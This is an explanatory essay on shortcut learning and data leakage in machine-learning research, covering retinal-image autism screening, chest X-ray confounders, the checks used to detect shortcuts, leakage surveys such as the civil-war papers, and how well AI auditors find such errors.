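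Doctors don't need a model to guess a patient's race, but a model that can do so could cause harm. If a device used race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, radiologists could not detect this by looking at the image. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology.

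Gichoya and colleagues go further and write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to recognize race, producing different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments did not test this, and later evidence for it is thin. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease, then measured how well a second model could predict race from the network's internal features. The AUROC was 0.64 for patients at the original hospital and 0.62 for patients at another. Sutariya and Petersen had already taken steps that reduce such bias, so other diagnostic models may have more of it. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUROC at the other hospital to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. They also cite earlier work in which diagnostic models contained about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that those models relied on race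 very little.

The race result is also relevant to the knee study. Gichoya and colleagues write that the pain model could not identify patients' race, but the pain team's checks do not establish that. Gichoya's team did not try to predict race from knee X-rays, but their success with hand X-rays makes it more plausible that knee X-rays also reveal race.

### Autism in retinal photographs

An editor should worry more about a perfect score than a good one. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (2023), Kim, Hong and colleagues photographed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in 479 autistic children and teenagers. They compared these images with existing photographs of 479 others of the same ages and sexes. Their model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, a perfect score, on test sets of roughly 72 people from each group.

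It is reasonable to look for signs of autism in retinal photographs. The retina develops from the same tissue as the brain, several earlier studies had found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in autistic people's eyes, and models can predict other unexpected traits, such as sex, from these photographs. Lai, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already tried to screen for autism this way in *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis*. According to Kim and colleagues, that model detected 96% of autistic children and correctly identified 91% of the others as not autistic, but the study was small.

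However, an average difference between groups falls far short of perfect separation. Clinicians diagnose autism by judging behaviour, and they sometimes disagree or make mistakes. A retinal test that always matched their diagnoses would have to reproduce their mistakes too.

The result may have a simpler explanation in how the photographs were collected. Kim and colleagues recruited the autistic participants through a psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The comparison photographs came from the same hospital's eye department and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. If the two groups' images came from different cameras, lighting or software, a model could separate them without learning anything about autism. Randomly assigning all of each person's images to either the training or the test set could not remove such a difference.

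The two sets of images did differ. Most of the comparison photographs had panels at the top and bottom showing age, sex and examination date, so the researchers sensibly cropped 10% from the top and bottom of every image. This removed the panels but could not remove any differences in colour, sharpness or file compression, which affect the whole picture. A cue tied only to the year would probably fail on comparison photographs from 2022. If a shortcut explains the perfect score, it more likely comes from how the hospital took or exported the two sets of images.

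Kim and colleagues also blacked out the least important parts of each image in steps. The AUROC stayed at 1.00 with only 10% of the image left, mostly around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They take this as evidence that autism affects the disc. But a camera's colour balance would also be detectable in 10% of an image, just as race was in one ninth of an X-ray. The disc is normally the brightest part of a retinal photograph, so differences in exposure may be especially easy to detect there.

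A further check has the same weakness. The model was far less certain about 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection than about the hospital's own images, but it might have behaved that way whether it had learned the signs of autism or had learned to tell two of the hospital's sources apart.

The most informative result comes from a secondary test in the paper, which tried to separate severe from milder autism using only the autistic participants, who had all come through the same department. The AUROC fell to 0.74 when severity was rated on a trained examiner's scale and to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, when it was rated on a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in. One would expect this drop if the perfect score came from the difference between the two sources. It does not prove that the main result is an artefact, because severity is a harder question and these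 tests used fewer photographs.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single hospital and that their model separates autistic children only from children with no psychiatric disorder. A clinic mostly has to distinguish autism from conditions such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The study therefore shows that the label is predictable in this dataset, but it does not establish a sign of autism in the retina and is even further from showing a benefit to patients. People are still pursuing the idea, and The Star's *A teenager just turned eye scans into an AI test for autism* (2026) describes a tool for autism and ADHD by 17-year-old Edward Kang.

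Kim and colleagues could run two checks on the photographs they already have. They could train a model on patches of retina well away from the optic disc. If it still scored 1.00, the disc would not be the explanation. They could also train a model to tell older comparison photographs from newer ones, a negative-control outcome that would show how easily it detects changes in equipment. Neither check could replace new data. A convincing study would photograph every child who arrives for an autism assessment, with the same camera and before anyone knows the diagnosis, and then test whether the model can identify those whom clinicians later diagnose.

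## How well the checks for shortcuts work

The checks suggested for the autism photographs can miss a shortcut that a model relies on, or raise a false alarm about a model that relies on none. Researchers cannot count these errors on ordinary data, because they do not know for certain what the model uses. They therefore plant a shortcut in the data and see which checks find it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups, and counted the model as reliant on the tag if more than 85% of the predictions switched to "pre-puberty". *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate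 Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted faint noise to imitate a scanner and small squares to imitate tags and devices.

Planted shortcuts are often stronger than natural ones, so a check that finds them may still miss a weaker cue.

### Predicting the label from metadata alone

In the easiest check, researchers train a simple model on facts about each image, such as the scanner, the date and the patient's age, but not on the image itself. They then compare its score with the image model's.

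*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam alone could predict five conditions in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. The AUROC was 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.72 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. An image model that scored 0.77 for an enlarged heart would have done no better than a model given only those three facts.

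A high metadata score is not proof of a shortcut. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites earlier findings that such a score does not show that a model uses the information, and that it gives only a lower bound on how much information is available. A low score clears only the facts that somebody recorded. (A negative-control label, such as beer drinking in the diet study, can expose cues that no table lists.)

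The check would have been easy to run on the autism photographs, where the date alone would probably separate the two groups well.

### Masking the region that matters

If a model detects lung disease, hiding the lungs should ruin its accuracy. Sourget and colleagues tested this with 93,203 PadChest X-rays. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images: complete, without the lungs, without a rectangular area containing the lungs, with only the lungs, and with only that rectangular area. The rectangle matters because removing only the lungs leaves their outline visible.

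Every version of the network beat chance. Even with the whole rectangle hidden in both training and testing, the lowest AUROC was 0.74, for pneumonia. Networks trained on complete images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs. On the lungs alone, their scores for effusion, pneumonia and partial lung collapse were near or below chance.

A radiology resident with five years' experience also read some of the masked images. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were evidently using information that doctors do not use.

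For a known disease, that is strong evidence of a shortcut. It is weaker evidence against a contrary finding, because there the model is supposed to detect something experts cannot see. Masking can also falsely suggest a shortcut if the mask leaves real signs of disease in view, as it did with the heart. A network trained on complete images may also do badly on masked ones only because they are unfamiliar.

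The same check on eye photographs seemed reassuring at first. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma using Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs from three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc.

| What the network saw | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
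| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks needed the disc, as they should. But doctors look at the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma. So the researchers enlarged the masks in only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma. The AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The network was therefore very sensitive to the size of the visible patch, and may have been using disc size instead of the relative size of the cup. The experiment does not show how much the network relied on disc size in unaltered photographs, but the masking scores alone would have given researchers no reason to suspect that it did.

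### Matching cases and controls

Matching removes a suspected shortcut from the data. If the sick and healthy groups have the same mix of scanners and dates, neither the scanner nor the date can help predict who is sick. The fingerprint researchers did something similar when they compared prints from different devices.

Whether researchers match the training data or only the test data makes a large difference. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect effusion in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large American collection. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with effusion or a woman without it. They tested the networks on three sets: a standard set, a balanced set in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images showed the combinations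 that had been rare in training.

| Training method | Standard test | Balanced test | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalanced, with disease and sex features separated | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

A researcher who compared the first two tests would have seen no drop in score and might have concluded that the ordinary network did not use the shortcut. Only the inverted test exposed it. The balanced score is still a fair estimate of accuracy when sex does not help predict the answer, but it does not show what the network relies on.

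Rebalancing means showing the network the rare combinations more often during training. The method in the last row also splits the network's internal features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and training then minimises

prediction error + λ × dependence between the two parts

where λ sets how heavily dependence counts. On chest X-rays this added almost nothing to rebalancing. It helped more on retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the shortcut, raising the inverted score from 0.90 to 0.98.

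How much these methods helped depended on how strong the shortcut was. In a third dataset, of handwritten digits, they brought no substantial gain until the cue and the label agreed in more than 85% of the relevant training images.

Researchers can match only on facts that somebody recorded correctly. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected five X-rays that a program had labelled as having no chest drain and found that three had one. Researchers also need enough patients in each group. In one of the paper's test sets, only four patients with a collapsed lung had been scanned on one of the two machines, too few to compare the machines reliably.

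### Testing at a new site

External validation misses any cue that both hospitals share, like the scanners in the illustrative calculation. Chest drains are a real example, because doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain and a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Pedersen and colleagues cite a model with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Other researchers found the same pattern in a second large collection, so testing a model trained on one collection against the other could easily have missed the problem.

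Suppose a model looks only for a drain, and that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have one, compared with 10% of other patients. Its AUROC is

(1 + 0.8 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.85

If a model relies on drains visible in X-rays and scores 0.85 at one hospital, it will score 0.85 again at a second hospital with the same treatment and X-ray practices, however many patients the researchers add. At a hospital that takes the X-ray before any treatment, no patient has a drain and the score falls to 0.5. The second hospital therefore needs to differ in the suspected cue, and being far from the first or having a different owner doesn't guarantee that.

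External validation also raises false alarms. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 X-rays from an American collection. The networks trained on the lungs alone scored only 0.53 to 0.60, although they could not have learned any cue from outside the lungs. The networks trained without the lung rectangle scored about the same, 0.52 to 0.58, so their low scores may not have come from a shortcut failing to transfer. All the test images were complete, which may have hurt the networks because they had trained on masked ones. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a paper on ultrasound, gives two other reasons why a model may fail on a new scanner: the images may be of poorer quality, or the machine may render the same anatomy differently.

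A drop in a model's performance at a new site is a good reason not to use it there, but it does not show that the original finding was an artefact.

### Editing one feature of an image

The most direct check is to change one thing in an image and see how the model's output changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this when they pasted in the tag. Convincingly editing a disease into an X-ray is harder.

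*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a text prompt and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely intact. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited images without seeing the prompts, and they judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight conditions tested, the requested disease appeared in 89–99% of the edits. The program was less reliable for emphysema and lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two.

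They then added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings and recorded how the scores from existing diagnostic models changed. In every model they tested, adding one disease also raised the scores for others. Even in Ark+, which relied on such shortcuts the least, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

The image-editing program may have caused some of this. The two readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images to which the program had added fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of the images for each other condition. A model that reports an enlarged heart in one of these images may therefore be right. A rise in the score for hernia after the program adds lung fluid is harder to explain this way, since Cooke and colleagues don't report that the program also tends to add hernias.

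Training a new model on both real and edited images reduced the problem. On the collection that supplied the real training images, its AUROC for lung fluid was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for a similar model trained only on real images. But each edited image had just one disease added, and the new model learned the opposite error, tending to underestimate one disease when another was present.

Editing an image tests only the feature that someone thought to change. It works better for drains and tags than for scanner type, which affects the whole image.

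### Reading a confounder inside the model

Researchers can train a small second model, called a probe, to identify a confounder, such as which scanner made an image, from a network's internal representation of that image. But the network may hardly use this information, as was the case with the pathology model UNI.

Checking whether a cue can be read from a network's features can easily raise false alarms. One of Müller and Berens's networks for handwritten digits scored 0.97 or 0.98 on all three test sets, so it hardly relied on the planted cue, the thickness of the pen stroke. Yet Müller and Berens could predict the thickness with 98% accuracy from the features the network used to recognize digits.

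*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* describes a way to test use more directly. The researchers trained a network to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, and a probe could read the scanner from its representation with an AUROC of 0.914. They then compared the weights *a* that the network used to identify a body part with the weights *b* that the probe used to identify a scanner:

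similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 0 means that the two decisions draw on unrelated features, and the values were consistently low. To test whether the method could detect a shortcut, the researchers planted one by taking most images of each body part from a single scanner. The similarity rose, especially in a network trained to predict both the body part and the scanner, while the accuracy stayed about the same. The method detects only simple, linear relationships, and it cannot show whether the network infers the body part from the scanner or the scanner from the body part.

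Combining detectors can help if people know how each one behaves. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detectors on artificial data with shortcuts of known strength. Three detectors always raised an alarm, even on data with no shortcut, and four never did. The results of those seven had a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not have changed anyone's mind. A rule that required at least seven of the 12 to raise an alarm gave no false alarms. Since three always did and four never did, the rule in effect required alarms from four of the remaining five. It missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five of the 12 detectors flagged.

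On real chest X-rays, the probes in the same study detected patients' sex but not their race, although other detectors flagged race and earlier work had shown that networks can predict it from such images. A negative result from a simple probe is therefore weak evidence that a confounder is absent.

All these methods require someone to name the confounder first. In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to remove that requirement in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They assembled 1,152 training X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither, so the drain perfectly predicted the diagnosis. They broke the X-ray model's representation into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. They then asked a language model, which saw no drain labels, to describe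 each feature and score from 0 to 10 how far it marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. It gave 38 features a score of at least 8, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads, text at the top of the image and a black strip at the edge.

The researchers then trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on the flagged features. They measured accuracy in the worst of four groups, defined by whether patients had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. That accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty method reached 56.0% or higher.

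This is promising, but each group had only 25 patients, and 56% is little better than a coin toss. The procedure also still relied partly on drain labels, which the researchers used to balance the 600 images on which they applied the flags and to choose the method's settings. They did not report how often the language model flagged a genuine sign of disease.

That last error matters most for a finding that contradicts expert consensus. The language model could identify a drain as irrelevant because doctors already know what a collapsed lung looks like. But there is no agreed sign of autism in the retina for the model to compare with, so it might flag a real discovery as spurious.

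### What a saliency map can show

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Papers often include one as evidence that the model relies on relevant parts of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four ways of making these maps. They scored each map on how closely it matched an ideal one that marked only the planted tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For hand X-rays, the maps averaged 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag. When it did not, they still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they often pointed to a tag the model wasn't using. When the planted cue was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

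They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to say on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without any explanation. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, it was 3 with a saliency map or either of two other kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model conclusively. Even among people who had been warned, only one method led to rejection, and it requires the user to name the suspected cue.

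*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges so broad a conclusion. It offers another way to compare explanation methods, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* ranks image regions by importance across a whole dataset, rather than judging maps one image at a time. It does this for the model under test, for one trained on balanced data and for one trained to predict the suspected confounder, such as sex. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the confounder model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model may be using the confounder. This can work even when people cannot see the cue, but it requires labels for the confounder and gives only correlational evidence.

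A saliency map can't establish a discovery, because it shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model used there. The glaucoma maps highlighted the optic disc, but the model could have been using either the correct sign of disease or just the size of the disc. Maps also can't single out scanner noise, because it covers the whole image. They are even harder to interpret when a finding contradicts expert consensus, because no one knows where the true sign should be and people can find a plausible explanation for almost any highlighted spot afterwards.

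### Choosing a check

The right check depends on which artefact critics suspect.

| Check | Artefact it can exclude | Artefact it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from metadata alone | A simple link between the label and recorded facts, if the score is near chance | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Mask the region of interest | Cues elsewhere in the image, if accuracy collapses without the region | The wrong feature inside the region, such as disc size |
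| Match on scanner and date in training and test data | Differences in scanner and date | Unrecorded or mislabelled differences, such as unnoticed drains |
| Test at a new site | Quirks of the first site | Cues that both sites share, such as treatment |
| Edit one feature | Reliance on that feature, if the edit is clean | Features that nobody edited |
| Read a confounder inside the model | A named confounder, if a sensitive probe finds no trace | Confounders that nobody named or that the probe cannot read |
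| Compare the weights for the label and the confounder | Simple, linear use of a named confounder | Complex combinations of cues |
| Ask an AI to flag internal features | Recognisable cues, such as tubes and text, once training penalises them | Cues that the AI does not recognise as irrelevant |
| Inspect a saliency map | None by itself, though it may point to a visible suspect | Image-wide cues, and the wrong feature in the right place |

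## Surveys of data leakage across the sciences

Most of the checks for shortcuts would have missed the mistake in the autism gene study, whose code also put about 80% of the test subjects in the training set. This kind of leakage can occur in any field that uses machine learning. The more common it is, the less weight institutions should give to a surprising score.

### Counting the affected papers

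Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the broadest count of papers affected by data leakage. Each field has its own words for leakage, so they could not search for it systematically and instead gathered reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's papers. By 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. They also keep a running list on a Princeton web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its last update, in May 2024, brought the total to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. There appears to be no newer total, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) still cites 648.

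The totals of 294 and 648 count papers that somebody found faulty. They can't be read as rates, because nobody knows how many papers in those fields used machine learning without a fault. The rise from 294 to 648 mainly reflects the larger number of reviews, and a single review of legal research found 156 of the 648. Kapoor and Narayanan call their 2023 total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

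Twenty of the 41 reviews report how many papers they covered. Together, these 20 found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This rate is a poor estimate for science as a whole, because researchers are more likely to review a field when they already suspect problems in it.

More recent reviews have found similar rates. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) found at least one of four common errors in 88 of 101 papers on recognising emotions from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found one type of leakage in 37 of 92 papers that predicted what would happen to patients during a hospital stay.

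| Papers reviewed | Year of review | Papers with leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2023 | 156 of 171 | 91% |
| Emotions from EEG | 2025 | 88 of 101 | 87% |
| Radiology | 2022 | 39 of 50 | 78% |
| Computer security | 2022 | 22 of 30 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 53 of 100 | 53% |
| Outcomes of a hospital stay | 2025 | 37 of 92 | 40% |
| Radiology, Covid-19 only | 2021 | 16 of 62 | 26% |
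| Software engineering | 2018 | 11 of 58 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 18 of 122 | 15% |

The two radiology reviews, published a year apart, reported rates of 26% and 78%. They covered different papers and counted different errors, so an editor who wants a base rate should check what a review counted before using its figure.

### The main kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings. The first heading covers studies that don't cleanly separate training data from test data. Some have no test set. In others, the test data influence how researchers prepare the data or choose the inputs, which was the suspected fault in the brain-scan study of suicidal thoughts. Duplicates can also end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has 20 patients with a rare disease, and the researchers copy each patient's record ten times to give the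 model more cases. If they split the data after copying, almost every sick patient in the test set will also have a copy in the training set, and a model can score well by memorizing individuals.

The second heading is illegitimate inputs, which are information the model would not have in real use. Ramadan and colleagues studied diagnostic codes, which hospitals finalise only after a patient has left. They trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to one American hospital, and each model had an AUROC of about 0.97. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A doctor deciding on treatment at admission would have none of these codes. According to the dataset's documentation, the codes come from after discharge, yet 37 of the 92 papers used them. Ramadan and colleagues did not measure how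 much the codes inflated those 37 papers' results.

The third heading covers test sets that do not represent the population the claim is about. For example, a study of tissue slides claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but different images from the same patient were in both the training and the test data. A model could have predicted the mutation by matching a test image to the same patient's training images. The same split would be fine for a claim about further slides from patients in the training data. Another study, on diagnosing autism, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Researchers can also test a model on events that happened before some of its training data was generated, which lets the model use information that was not available at the time.

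Khan and colleagues showed how serious this kind of error can be by fitting an EEG cap to a watermelon. They took 40 one-minute recordings and gave each a random label, so there was nothing to learn. They then cut each recording into short segments and split the segments at random between training and test data, as 58 of the 101 papers appeared to have done. Their classifier labels a segment from the labels of the five most similar training segments. Segments from the same recording tend to resemble each other, so the classifier can match a test segment to others from its recording and copy their label.

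Dividing segments of the same recording between the training and test sets raised accuracy on real recordings from people watching music videos from about 53% to over 90% when the researchers cut each minute into six segments, and to nearly 100% with 60 segments. Accuracy stayed at about 52% when they kept all the segments of a recording in the same set. It rose in much the same way on the watermelon data, which is a strong negative control because a watermelon has no emotions to detect.

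### How much a leak inflates the score

Some leaks hardly affect results. Roth ran the same analysis with and without a single leak on up to 2,047 datasets and compared the AUROCs. Rescaling the inputs with averages from the whole dataset, a textbook example of leakage, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among several models by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points added 0.045, though the latter gain disappeared in datasets of about 5,000 rows. Copies of test cases in the training data could add more than 0.07 in extreme conditions, depending on how readily the model memorised.

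These averages come from tables in which each row is assumed to be independent, and half of the tables had more than about 1,900 rows. Roth leaves open whether the averages apply to images or to repeated measurements of the same people. Leakage can inflate accuracy far more when samples are small. When Khan and colleagues used the test data to tune their model's settings on the 40 watermelon recordings, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 77.6%. A reviewer therefore needs to know which leak a study has and how many independent people or recordings it used, as well as whether it has a leak at all.

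Data leakage also distorts meta-analyses. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, re-examined a meta-analysis of models that predict whether treatment for depression will work. The meta-analysis had found brain scans more informative than clinical data such as symptoms. At least 20 of the scan studies (45%) and five of the clinical ones (38%) described procedures consistent with leakage. The meta-analysis measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is 1 for a useless test and rises as the test improves. Excluding the suspect studies lowered the average from about 12.6 to 7.5 for scans and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data. Scans still predicted better, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04).

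### Predicting civil wars

Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts such as a country's wealth, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. For decades they mostly used logistic regression. Then several papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, were close to perfect and far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data.

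Four of the 12 papers had leakage, and these were the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations. One team imputed the training and test data together, filling in missing values with estimates based on the rest of the data. Two other papers incorrectly reused a dataset with imputed values, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

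If the method used to impute missing values draws on the outcome column, an imputed value can reveal whether a war broke out. Roth lists no experiment on imputation alone, and the tiny effect of rescaling does not show that imputation is harmless.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic models performed this well even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

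No reader could have found any of these errors from the papers alone. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an early version of the study, states this, as does the Princeton web page. Even an expert in both civil wars and machine learning could not have found the leak by refereeing the manuscript. Kapoor and Narayanan found it because they had the code and data.

Khan and colleagues had a different experience with the EEG papers, most of which they judged by their text because only eight of the 101 gave working links to code or models. Authors often described the faulty procedure openly, such as cutting up the recordings and then splitting the pieces at random. Khan and colleagues conclude that peer reviewers should have noticed. Both accounts can be right, because the methods section usually reveals a mistaken plan but not a mistake in carrying out a sound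 one. The autism gene study, for example, had a sound plan but faulty code.

### How well automated auditors find such errors

Few reviewers have time to read code, so researchers have been testing whether AI can do it. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that asks a small AI model 66 set questions about a piece of scientific code. On data-science notebooks that people had already labelled, it found every case in which the author had prepared the training and test data together, and 65% of its alarms for this error were correct. But it found only 18% of the cases of another error, multi-test leakage, and none of those in which the same data were in both training and test sets, which was the error that discredited the autism gene study.

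The program did less well on the code of published papers. In one sample of 38 papers, 62% of its alarms were correct, and in a second sample, which Samsonau had not used to improve the questions, 54% were. For the most serious errors, which include leakage, only 5 of 21 alarms were correct. Another AI model judged whether the alarms were correct, and nobody counted the errors that the program missed. The program might do better with a larger model.

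Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a stronger system, in which one company's AI model checks work by another company's model. The faults, planted or natural, were of many kinds and not specifically leakage. With eight readings, the system flagged 88% of defective scientific programs but also 69% of correct ones. Some of the false alarms arose because the instructions described a whole problem when each program had to solve only one step. With clearer instructions, the system flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones.

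It distinguished faulty from clean better with tables of data, flagging 46% of the faulty tables and 3% of the clean ones. However, it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column. A simple rule-based script, written from the description of each table, flagged 66% of the faulty tables with no false alarms. Together, the two flagged 80% of the faulty tables.

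*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) reports the most encouraging result on detecting leakage, but its test is the weakest. Varga gave six AI models a paper that reported 99% accuracy in recognising gestures in drone video. The paper used recordings of six people, with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. All six models concluded that the same people probably appeared in both the training and test data. However, the instructions asked whether the paper was free from leakage and told the models where to look. Varga included no sound paper for comparison, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and inferred the leak from the paper's text without seeing the code.

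| Auditor and task | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Samsonau: data prepared together, in labelled notebooks | 100% | 35% of alarms |
| Samsonau: same data in training and test, in labelled notebooks | 0% | Not applicable |
| Samsonau: most serious errors, in published code | Unknown | 76% of alarms |
| Dong: scientific programs, clearer instructions | 73% | 36% of correct programs |
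| Dong: tables of data | 46% | 3% of clean tables |
| Varga: one paper, six models | 6 of 6 models | Not tested |

The two ways of reporting false alarms are not comparable, because the share of alarms that are wrong depends on how common the error is in the sample, while the share of error-free work that gets flagged does not.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) shows why a test of AI auditors needs error-free examples. It pairs programs that test trading strategies on past prices with copies that contain a planted error. In one pair, the AI auditor correctly found that the faulty program used future prices, but it also reported leakage in the clean version. Someone who saw only the second report might have thought it was correct.

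AI models can also notice a leak and still accept it. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sound experimental plan and a copy with one planted flaw. On pairs selected to be difficult, the best models chose correctly in both orders of presentation about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one case, a model chose the flawed plan because that plan openly disclosed its leak. Only 2.8% of the flaws were leaks, so the 78% is weak evidence of how well models detect leakage.

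Human review is the relevant comparison, and it misses many flaws. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, the most thorough one found 64% of the critical flaws in manuscripts and human reviews found 31%, counting flaws of every kind.

An auditor may not even need the code. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI model found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 clinical models when all it could do was send them made-up patients and read their predictions. An ordinary script found all 24, but it relied on a list of established risk factors to spot effects that pointed the wrong way. That is a serious limitation for contrary findings, because such a check would flag the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia whether the rule was a mistake or a discovery.

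### What a surprising score suggests before anyone sees the code

Leaks affected a third of the 12 civil-war papers, but all four that reported the surprising result. Four papers are a very small sample, but this pattern is generally to be expected because leaks raise scores, which makes them more common among papers with unusually high scores than in the field as a whole. An editor who applies the field's average rate to a startling paper will probably underestimate the risk of leakage.

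*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) graded the papers it reviewed by how much leakage they appeared to have. The 14 papers with the most had a mean accuracy of 95%, about two standard deviations above the mean of 80% for the five with the least. The comparison is small and does not prove that leakage caused the difference, but it suggests that editors could compare a new score with those of the field's most careful studies and treat a large gap as a reason to ask for the code.

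The surveys also help estimate the hardest number in Bayes' rule, the chance of a high score if the claim is false. The illustrative calculation used 30%. Leakage alone would produce that figure in a field where half of the studies had leaks and three in five of those leaks were large enough to give a false claim a high score. The reviews found leaks in about half of studies. Three in five is plausible for small studies with repeated measurements, but much too high for large tables of independent cases, if Roth's results are a guide.

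Some of this risk is visible in the manuscript. A reviewer can ask how many separate people the data came from, whether the researchers split the data by person, when each input was recorded, and how many versions of the model the team tried. The uncertainty of the score matters too. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers compared models without reporting it, and in one of them the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its AUROC of 0.85 could plausibly have been anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

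A bad answer to one of these questions is strong evidence of a problem, while good answers are much weaker evidence that there is none. The same is true of an automated audit. Suppose an editor thinks a program has a 50% chance of being faulty, and that Dong's rates for scientific programs apply. If the audit flags a fault, that probability rises to 67%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 30%. Either result could help the editor decide which papers need a human expert, but neither is enough to accept or reject a finding.

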